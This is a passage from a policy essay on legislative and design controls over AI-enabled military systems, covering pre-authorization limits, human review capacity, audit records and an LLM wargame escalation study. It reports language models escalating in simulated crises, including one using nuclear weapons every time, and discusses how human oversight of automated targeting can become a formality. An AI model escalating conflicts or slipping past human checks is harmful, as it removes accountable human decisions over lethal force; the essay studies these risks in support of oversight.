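No legislature can debate a strike that happens within a minute, so Deeks's remedies apply mainly before a system enters service. Legislators need enough technical knowledge to ask what would trigger the system and enough time to set limits. The foreign and justice ministries need to be involved while the defence ministry is still writing the system's rules. They also need staff who understand the technology, or they will have to accept the programmers' description of it.

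In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks takes the American law on covert action as a model for regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI. Under that law, the president must approve a covert operation in writing and notify the congressional intelligence committees. The approval cannot cover an operation that has already happened. A similar law for AI would stop a president from approving an AI system's strike after the fact, and voters could later learn who had approved it. It would do less to secure legislative consent, because the committees would be notified but could not veto the strike.

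A stronger law would limit what a president or cabinet may authorize in advance. It could let a ship's system intercept incoming missiles at any time but require a named official to approve an attack on another state's territory. It could specify which opponents and weapons the rule covers, and how many times the system may respond before a person has to decide.

The last of these limits could slow a spiral between two automated systems. In the earlier example, each move was 10 percent stronger than the one before. If a law allowed one side only a single automatic response, a person on that side would have to choose the next response after the rival replied. That reply would be about 1.2 times as strong as the original provocation, instead of 17 times, though the rival could keep attacking while the person decided.

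An expiry date would also help, because a legislature finds it much harder to withdraw permission than to refuse it. Suppose Congress authorizes the rule on shore batteries permanently and later changes its mind. If the president vetoes the repeal, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the authority instead lapses after two years, a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

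Expiry also affects who takes responsibility. A leader who approves a permanent system can leave most of the risk to successors, but if the authority to use it expires every two years, each new government must decide whether to ask for it again. Renewal could become a routine line in a long defence bill. A separate vote would make that less likely, but only if legislators want to know what they are renewing.

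Prompt notice is easier for parliament to obtain than a veto, but its value depends on what triggers it. If the navy must notify parliament within 48 hours of a strike, members learn about the strike on the shore battery after the neighbour has had time to respond. If it must notify them when it switches on the system, they may have months to object. A good law would require both, so that parliament can question the rule when the system is switched on and see how the system applied it after a strike.

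Section 1647 draws on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would have exempted some weapons that no human continuously monitored if the defence secretary found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would first have had to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could have blocked the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

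The committee's text omits this clause. The omission removes one way that unmonitored weapons could escape the rules, but it also removes a way for legislators to object to a particular weapon before its use. Courts might have struck the clause down, since under *INS v. Chadha* Congress can't overrule the executive without passing a law. Congress could avoid the problem by banning the exemption unless both chambers pass a law approving it.

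### Cyber operations as a precedent

A 2018 American law already gives the military advance permission to respond to cyberattacks by four named countries, and requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress on what it has done under this authority.

A law on preset military responses could use the same structure. It might allow the navy to strike a battery that had fired on a ship, but only in a named strait, only while the battery remained a threat, and only with conventional weapons. After a strike, the navy would have to send parliament the system's records and explain why the conditions had applied. Parliament could then judge whether the government had stayed within its authority.

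The precedent has two weaknesses. Congress left human officials to decide who was responsible for an attack and how to respond, so the law is evidence that a legislature can set conditions in advance, but not that a machine can apply them. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the reports have changed any operation. Members of Congress can ask useful questions only if the reports cover what went wrong as well as what the military did.

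Cyber operations may also be an easy test of this approach, because many of them do repairable damage, whereas a mistaken missile strike kills people. A legislature that authorizes disabling a server in advance has good reason to set much narrower conditions for attacking a barracks.

### Counting attacks instead of casualties

Limits on automated strikes would do little to restrain a president who personally orders a long drone campaign and argues that it does not count as hostilities. A new definition of hostilities could cover such a campaign if it were based on the use of force rather than on the danger to the country's own troops.

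In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed such a definition in the National Security Powers Act. The definition covered lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, including remote and intermittent attacks. The bill would also have shortened the 60-day limit on unauthorized wars to 20 days, cut off money for operations that exceeded the limit, and made new authorizations expire after two years. Congress did not pass it.

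Under this definition, the strikes on alleged drug boats would have counted as hostilities even if no American was in danger. So would a strike by an uncrewed frigate on the battery and its barracks. A government could tell in advance whether the law applied by asking whether its weapons might kill someone, instead of predicting whether the enemy could shoot back.

The definition still has gaps. A cyberattack that destroyed a country's bank records would not obviously count as lethal. Lawyers might also argue about whether an autonomous boat is part of the "forces", so a new law should name uncrewed systems. But a broad definition could start the clock whenever a ship shoots down a threatening drone. Congress could avoid many pointless reports by exempting interceptions that do not reach another state's territory.

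German law has a related problem. It requires parliamentary approval when soldiers take part in armed operations or are likely to. This is stricter than a casualty test, because parliament must usually approve a deployment before anyone gets hurt. But because the law refers to soldiers, a government could argue that no soldier took part if a machine attacks on its own, while its critics would point to the officers who switched it on. Parliament would do better to settle that question before a crisis.

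### Rivals, speed, secrecy and the courts

Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that adversaries may not accept limits that the United States adopts, and that restraint which only slows American forces could cause more harm. "Unilateral restraint is not arms control", it argues, and international limits will matter only if states can verify them and punish cheating.

This is a strong argument against slowing a ship's defences, but a weaker one against requiring a minister's approval before an attack on another country. Much of the benefit of that approval, such as stopping a flawed system from attacking the wrong battery, does not depend on whether the rival has a similar law. A public limit might also reassure the rival that it has less need to automate, but only if the rival believes that the government obeys its own law.

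Most proposals allow for self-defence, which can leave no time for a minister's approval. The Senate text exempts operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they target objects rather than people. The exemption would probably let the frigate's system shoot down a second missile, but it is poorly suited to a strike on a battery beside a barracks.

Waiting still leaves the frigate with a 7 percent chance of another hit if a second launch is 70 percent likely and its defences stop nine missiles in ten. If they stop only half, the chance is 35 percent, and a captain could reasonably want to destroy the battery before the cabinet meets. A law could let the captain do so but require that a person make the decision and report it immediately. Someone could still be blamed for the strike, but in such a case the law could not give parliament a say beforehand.

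Secrecy is harder to overcome. A government has good reasons to hide the exact conditions under which its weapons fire, because an enemy who knew them could avoid triggering the weapons or trigger them deliberately. It can cite the same reasons to hide embarrassing failures. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay notifying Congress of some high-consequence uses if immediate disclosure could endanger national security. The delay may protect an operation, but it can also last until the decision no longer matters.

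A legislature can reduce this problem by letting a few members and technically trained staff examine the full rules in secret, while the government publishes the rules' general limits. Voters could then know that the navy is allowed to strike shore batteries automatically, but not which radar signals would trigger an attack. This arrangement depends on those members being willing to challenge the government over things they cannot discuss in public, because voters will have little other information for judging the rules.

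Finally, American courts rarely enforce limits on a president's power to wage war. They dismissed the suit over Kosovo and, in 2011, one by members of Congress over Libya. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Captain Nathan Smith, an army officer who argued that Congress had not authorized the war against Islamic State in which he was serving. If machines replace officers, fewer people will be in a position to bring such a case.

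Laws can work even without judges to enforce them. A rule that bars the Pentagon from buying or using an unreviewed system takes effect long before a crisis, because lawyers and contracting officials have to check whether the review took place. Congress can also forbid spending on such a system, and federal officials risk discipline or even criminal charges if they knowingly spend money against the law. Prosecutions are almost unknown, but most officials do not want to risk one. The risk will not deter a president who orders officials to spend the money anyway and promises to protect them.

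Courts elsewhere have done more. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have asked the Bundestag before letting German crews join surveillance flights over Turkey during the Iraq war. The planes had not fired at anyone, but the court found there had been concrete reasons to expect the crews to become involved in fighting. The ruling strengthened parliament's position in later deployments. But it came five years after the flights, so even a court willing to enforce such a law may rule far too late to stop the first strike.

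## Designing systems that leave room for restraint

The design of the frigate's systems can prevent a first strike because it determines what the software can do at 2:11 a.m., before any minister is on the phone. A court would rule too late to prevent the strike. Design mainly protects the constraints that need time and an accountable person, and it does little for those that depend on soldiers and taxpayers.

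### Separating interception from retaliation

The frigate's system may have only seconds to shoot down a second missile, but the strike on the shore battery can wait if the ship survives. The navy can therefore give the system permanent authority to intercept incoming missiles but no authority to strike back. If the system were authorized to do both, it would launch the strike at 2:11 and ministers would have one minute. With authority only to intercept, it can defend the ship while the cabinet assembles at 3:00. If the emergency has passed by then, the constitution requires parliament to vote on the strike.

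Militaries have long accepted automated interception. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used automated weapons, including the Phalanx guns that defend ships, since the early 1980s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) exempts such defences from its senior review under much the same conditions as the Senate committee's bill does.

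Waiting is safer if the ship has plenty of interceptors. Suppose the battery fires every ten minutes until three o'clock, five missiles in all. If the ship's defences stop nine missiles in ten, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one gets through. Firing two interceptors at each missile lowers the chance to 5 percent if their failures are unrelated, but uses ten interceptors. A government that wants its cabinet to have fifty minutes to decide has to buy enough interceptors to protect the ship for that long.

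The two authorities are harder to separate in practice, because destroying a launcher also prevents its next shot. The same weapon may also serve both purposes. The US Navy's SM-6 missile, for example, can intercept aircraft and missiles or attack ships. Engineers would therefore have to separate the permissions in the software, so that the defensive program cannot fire any weapon at a target on land. The neighbour could not see this restriction from outside, so it might still fear an automatic strike.

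### Limits on delegated strikes

If a government still pre-authorizes some strikes, engineers can build the legal limits into the software. The table lists possible limits for the frigate.

| Limit | Example | Decision that stays with ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Launch sites within 5 km of the coast | Whether to hit the command post 40 km inland |
| Duration | The first ten minutes after an attack | Whether to retaliate once the danger has passed |
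| Target | A launcher with no housing within 500 metres | Whether to risk killing people in the barracks |
| Amount | Two missiles in any 24 hours | Whether to keep fighting after the neighbour replies |

Limits like these protect legislative consent, because members of parliament can understand what they are approving. The limit on force has to cover the whole crisis. If the rule allowed two missiles per provocation, twelve provocations in one night could lead to 24 missiles being fired, even though nobody had decided to bombard the coast.

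The limit on targets depends on accurate data. The American strike on the school in Minab killed more than 170 people. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to a preliminary military assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. A rule against attacking schools would not have stopped a system that relied on those maps.

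### When the link to leaders fails

Enemy jamming could cut the frigate off from headquarters just when the system needs instructions. The 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and place to stop the engagement or get its operator's input before continuing. The Soviet Perimeter system, built in case an enemy killed the country's leaders, instead gained authority when it lost contact with them. In the strait scenario, the prime minister is only asleep, so the system can keep intercepting missiles and track the battery without firing on it until somebody restores the link.

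Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that a system should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." It should lose permission to strike as soon as its evidence becomes unreliable, but one clean reading should not restore that permission. Suppose jamming leaves a one-in-five chance of a clean reading each second. A system that needs one clean reading gets its permission back after about five seconds on average. If it needs ten in a row, the chance of getting them in any given ten seconds is about one in ten million.

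An enemy could still stop jamming for ten seconds to make the system fire when it suited the enemy. A strike on another country's territory should therefore also require a new order from a person. Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the radar track or the software version changed before launch, the system would need new permission.

### Pauses and a second assessment

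Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. The advocacy group would exempt urgent defences and let commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. It argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven.

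Those figures rest partly on a study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them. Telling whether a radar track is an airliner is probably much harder. The group itself says the pause does not guarantee meaningful oversight. A five-second pause may give an officer a chance to notice an obvious mistake, but it does not help a cabinet that needs fifty minutes.

The length of a pause should therefore depend on who needs the chance to object. A few seconds might be enough before another shot at a target that a person has already approved. The first strike on foreign territory should wait for a minister, and a campaign for parliament. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, defends such delays as useful slack. He compares war decisions made without slack to the "just in time" supply chains that failed during the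 COVID-19 pandemic.

A pause also fails if people do not know what will end it. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Before the second accident, an officer ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the order released an automatic attack. The frigate's controls should clearly distinguish the button that prepares a weapon from the one that fires it.

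Ministers could use the pause to hear a second assessment. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* suggests having independent teams challenge an algorithm's recommendations before anyone acts on them, and a brief by Yee-Kuang Heng in Erskine's report recommends something similar for intelligence analysis. In the strait, a second team would make the case for waiting and tell the prime minister about the options the system left out. This would restore some of the influence that diplomats and other officials lose when a machine prepares the plans. It would also counter what Renic calls action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing might work better, as when goalkeepers dive for a penalty instead of standing still.

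The second team needs its own data and software. Suppose each of two systems mistakes an accident for an attack 10 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both make the mistake only 1 percent of the time, but if they share a faulty radar feed, the rate could still be 10 percent. Requiring the systems to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each detects 90 percent of them and their errors are unrelated, both detect only 81 percent. That is too low for intercepting missiles, but more acceptable for retaliation, which ministers can still order later.

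Consulting an official critic can also become a formality. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after it failed to foresee the attack of October 1973. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took the country by surprise.

### How many seconds each recommendation gets

Whether human approval means anything depends partly on how much time reviewers have for each decision. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hoped the Maven targeting system would help units make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The army corps that developed it had a targeting cell of about 20 people. The table shows how long each recommendation would get at that rate if the reviewers did nothing else.

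| Reviewers | Seconds for each recommendation |
|---|---|
| 20, each working alone | 72 |
| 20, working in pairs | 36 |
| 5, each working alone | 18 |
| 1 | 3.6 |

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the time a proper review of each takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If a proper check of a target takes five minutes, 20 people can check 240 an hour. If 1,000 targets arrive an hour, they can check 24 percent and must approve or reject the rest more or less blindly.

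Suppose 5 percent of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a proper check catches four errors in five. With enough reviewers to check every recommendation, 10 of the 50 errors would get through. If the 20 reviewers check 240 and sign off on the other 760 unchecked, human approval is a formality for most targets, and about 40 errors get through.

Naito, who wrote about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis. *L* is the uncertain part because nobody has established how long a proper check of a military target takes.

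American forces in Iran worked through fewer than 1,000 targets an hour. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives 1,000 for the opening day. Twenty people working twelve-hour shifts could have spent about 14 minutes on each of those 1,000 targets. They would have had less time for each if they also had to review many targets that they rejected.

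The pace of the war alone did not force anyone to approve targets in seconds. These figures do not include how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so we cannot tell from them whether approval had become "a mere formality", as one expert quoted by Klare feared. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, who promised that humans would always make the final decisions while AI turned hours of work into seconds. Both could be true if officers spent some of the time they saved on checking.

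Reviewers may hurry even when no one orders them to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who knows that each extra minute on one item delays everything behind it. As the queue grows, the reviewer checks only the items that look riskiest. In war, the items in the queue may be targets that could move or open fire.

Experience may also reduce scrutiny. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code written by AI systems. The share they approved rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. They also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, and approval of human-written code fell over the same months. The AI systems may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and approving bad code is far less serious than approving a bad target. Still, a navy should not assume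 that an officer who checked carefully in the first month will do so in the twelfth.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the number of recommendations keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth if the workload rises by 30 percent a year. Naito therefore prefers to limit how much arrives for review. That should be easier for a navy than for a patent office, because the navy controls how many recommendations its software produces.

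A navy could also test its reviewers by slipping in recommendations it knows are wrong, as airports test screeners by adding fake images of weapons to baggage scans. If officers approve most of them, the review is not working, no matter how many seconds they spend on each one. Renic wants similar tests of decisions to go to war, to find the point at which leaders can no longer exercise control.

A short list of plans gives a cabinet more time to argue about each one. In half an hour, it can spend ten minutes on each of three plans but only two and a half on each of twelve, and adding ministers would not give it more time. A short list leaves room for restraint only if it includes an option that does not use force.

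### Records that show who decided

Voters and legislators can punish a leader for a decision only if they can find out who made it. The 2023 directive requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel are inside the military. A parliamentary inquiry would need a record that outsiders could follow.

| Time | Entry | What an inquiry could learn |
|---|---|---|
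| 2:10 | Sensor data exactly as the ship received it | Whether the hit looked deliberate |
| 2:12 | Software version, instructions and every estimate: 45, 60 and 70 percent | Whether somebody repeated the question until the answer suited them |
| 2:14 | Three strike plans, and the options that the system ranked too low to display | How the choice became so narrow |
| 2:17 | The second team's objection, and who heard it | Whether the prime minister knew the case for waiting |
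| 2:21 | The prime minister's decision, with a reason in one sentence | Who decided, and why |

If a preset rule had triggered the missile launch, the record would also need to show who wrote the rule, who approved it and when they last renewed it. Otherwise an inquiry might blame the officer on duty for a choice the cabinet had made earlier.

Even a complete record will not fully explain the system's advice. Erskine and Jenny Davis warn in Erskine's report that nobody can audit particular steps inside a machine-learning system. Investigators could run the software again with one fact changed, but only if the navy keeps the exact version and settings. If the recommendation stays the same after they remove the radar evidence, for instance, that evidence probably did not produce it.

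Good records can also reduce a leader's fear of blame for rejecting the machine's advice, because the second team's objection would show that waiting had serious support at the time.

A government can keep all of this secret. The Pentagon and Maven's main contractor declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed in Iran. One partial remedy is to give parliament a digital fingerprint of each entry on the day it is made. This is a short code computed from the file, and an edited file would produce a different code. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the operation. Someone would still have to make the government hand over the record, but parliament could then use the fingerprint to check that it was the original.

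### Instructions that reduce escalation

Developers can also change the advice itself. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested two simple ways to do this. They adapted a wargame by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, which has eight countries, 14 days of play and 27 kinds of action. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and began the game with no crisis under way.

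One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The other added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score per country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
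| Told to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in any of the ten runs, compared with about six in the original version. Every version still led to some escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control much of this behaviour.

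The results are good evidence that a few words can change a model's advice, but much weaker evidence that the advice would be safe in a crisis. They come from one small model in a game that did not begin with an attack. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is peaceful. Suppose a model must answer with one word and has a 20 percent chance of choosing "strike" at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.5, the chance falls to about 6 percent. But if the chance is 60 percent at 1.0, it rises to about 69 percent at 0.5, and at temperatures near zero the model recommends a strike almost every time. A low temperature would not have restrained GPT-5.2 in Payne's games with deadlines, where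 it used nuclear weapons every time.

Anyone who can add 50 words can also delete them or replace them with a demand for quick victory. Elbaum and Panter point out that escalation is sometimes the right choice and want users to fit the advice to their own aims. Ministers should therefore approve the wording, and an inquiry should be able to read it.

### What restraint can cost

A rival can exploit a pause if it can gain something before the pause ends. If the neighbour knows that the cabinet needs fifty minutes, it might seize an undefended island in forty. Osonde Osoba describes a similar danger in Erskine's report, that slow procedures for responsible AI weaken deterrence by making a state take longer to decide. Stationing troops on the island would be better than automating a strike, because the troops could resist at once without widening the war.

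Jamming creates the same problem. If a weapon loses permission to strike whenever its sensors fail, an enemy has a reason to jam them constantly. Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam them anyway, and that letting a weapon keep full authority to strike on bad evidence is worse. He suggests deciding beforehand what a jammed weapon may still do, such as return to a safe area or attack a few kinds of target that several of its own sensors can confirm. His answer is more convincing for the frigate, which can still defend itself, than for an army that would lose a battle if its weapons stopped firing.

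A government may also replace a restrained system with a less restrained one. After Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it, according to Klare. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The evidence doesn't go that far, since a government can reject a supplier's limits and keep its own. But the US government's own limits are changing too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that.

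Some designs are harder to undo than others. An official can rewrite a model's instructions in minutes, but if a ship's strike missiles require a code from the defence ministry, the ship would need new equipment before software could fire them. Buyers also influence what companies build. A navy that tests competing systems only for speed will buy the fastest one. It could also test how often each system recommends attacking after an accident, and reject those that do so too often.

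### When a state can afford to wait

Waiting makes sense if ministers are likely to learn something important and unlikely to lose much in the meantime. Let *m* be the chance that a delay reveals a good reason not to strike, and *M* the harm that a mistaken strike would do. Let *d* be the chance that the delay costs the state its ability to respond, and *D* the harm that would follow. The state should wait if

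*m* × *M* > *d* × *D*

If *m* is 10 percent, *M* is 100 and *D* is 200, waiting is better as long as *d* is below 5 percent. A navy with submarines at sea and several bases probably meets that condition after losing the use of one frigate, but a small state whose only combat aircraft share one runway may not. The small state could make waiting safer by spreading the aircraft out, which would give its cabinet more time to decide.

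Surviving forces must also be able to receive orders, or leaders will be tempted to authorize their use in advance. Survivable weapons do not protect everything a state values. If an enemy occupied a border town, the weapons would still exist, but by then the government might have to fight a much larger war to retake the town.

Direct communication raises *m*, because the other side may be able to explain what happened. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of the crew. The US Navy launched carrier aircraft to help. About two hours after the attack began, Israel reported that it had attacked the ship by mistake, and the Navy then recalled the aircraft. Some survivors have never believed that the attack was a mistake. President Johnson also used the hotline to Moscow to tell Soviet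 leaders why American aircraft had been flying towards the ship.

Israel was a friendly state, so Washington had more reason to accept its explanation than the prime minister would have to accept the neighbour's in the strait. A rival may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline would help the frigate's government only if somebody in the neighbour's capital knew what the battery's crew had done and was willing to admit it before the cabinet decided.
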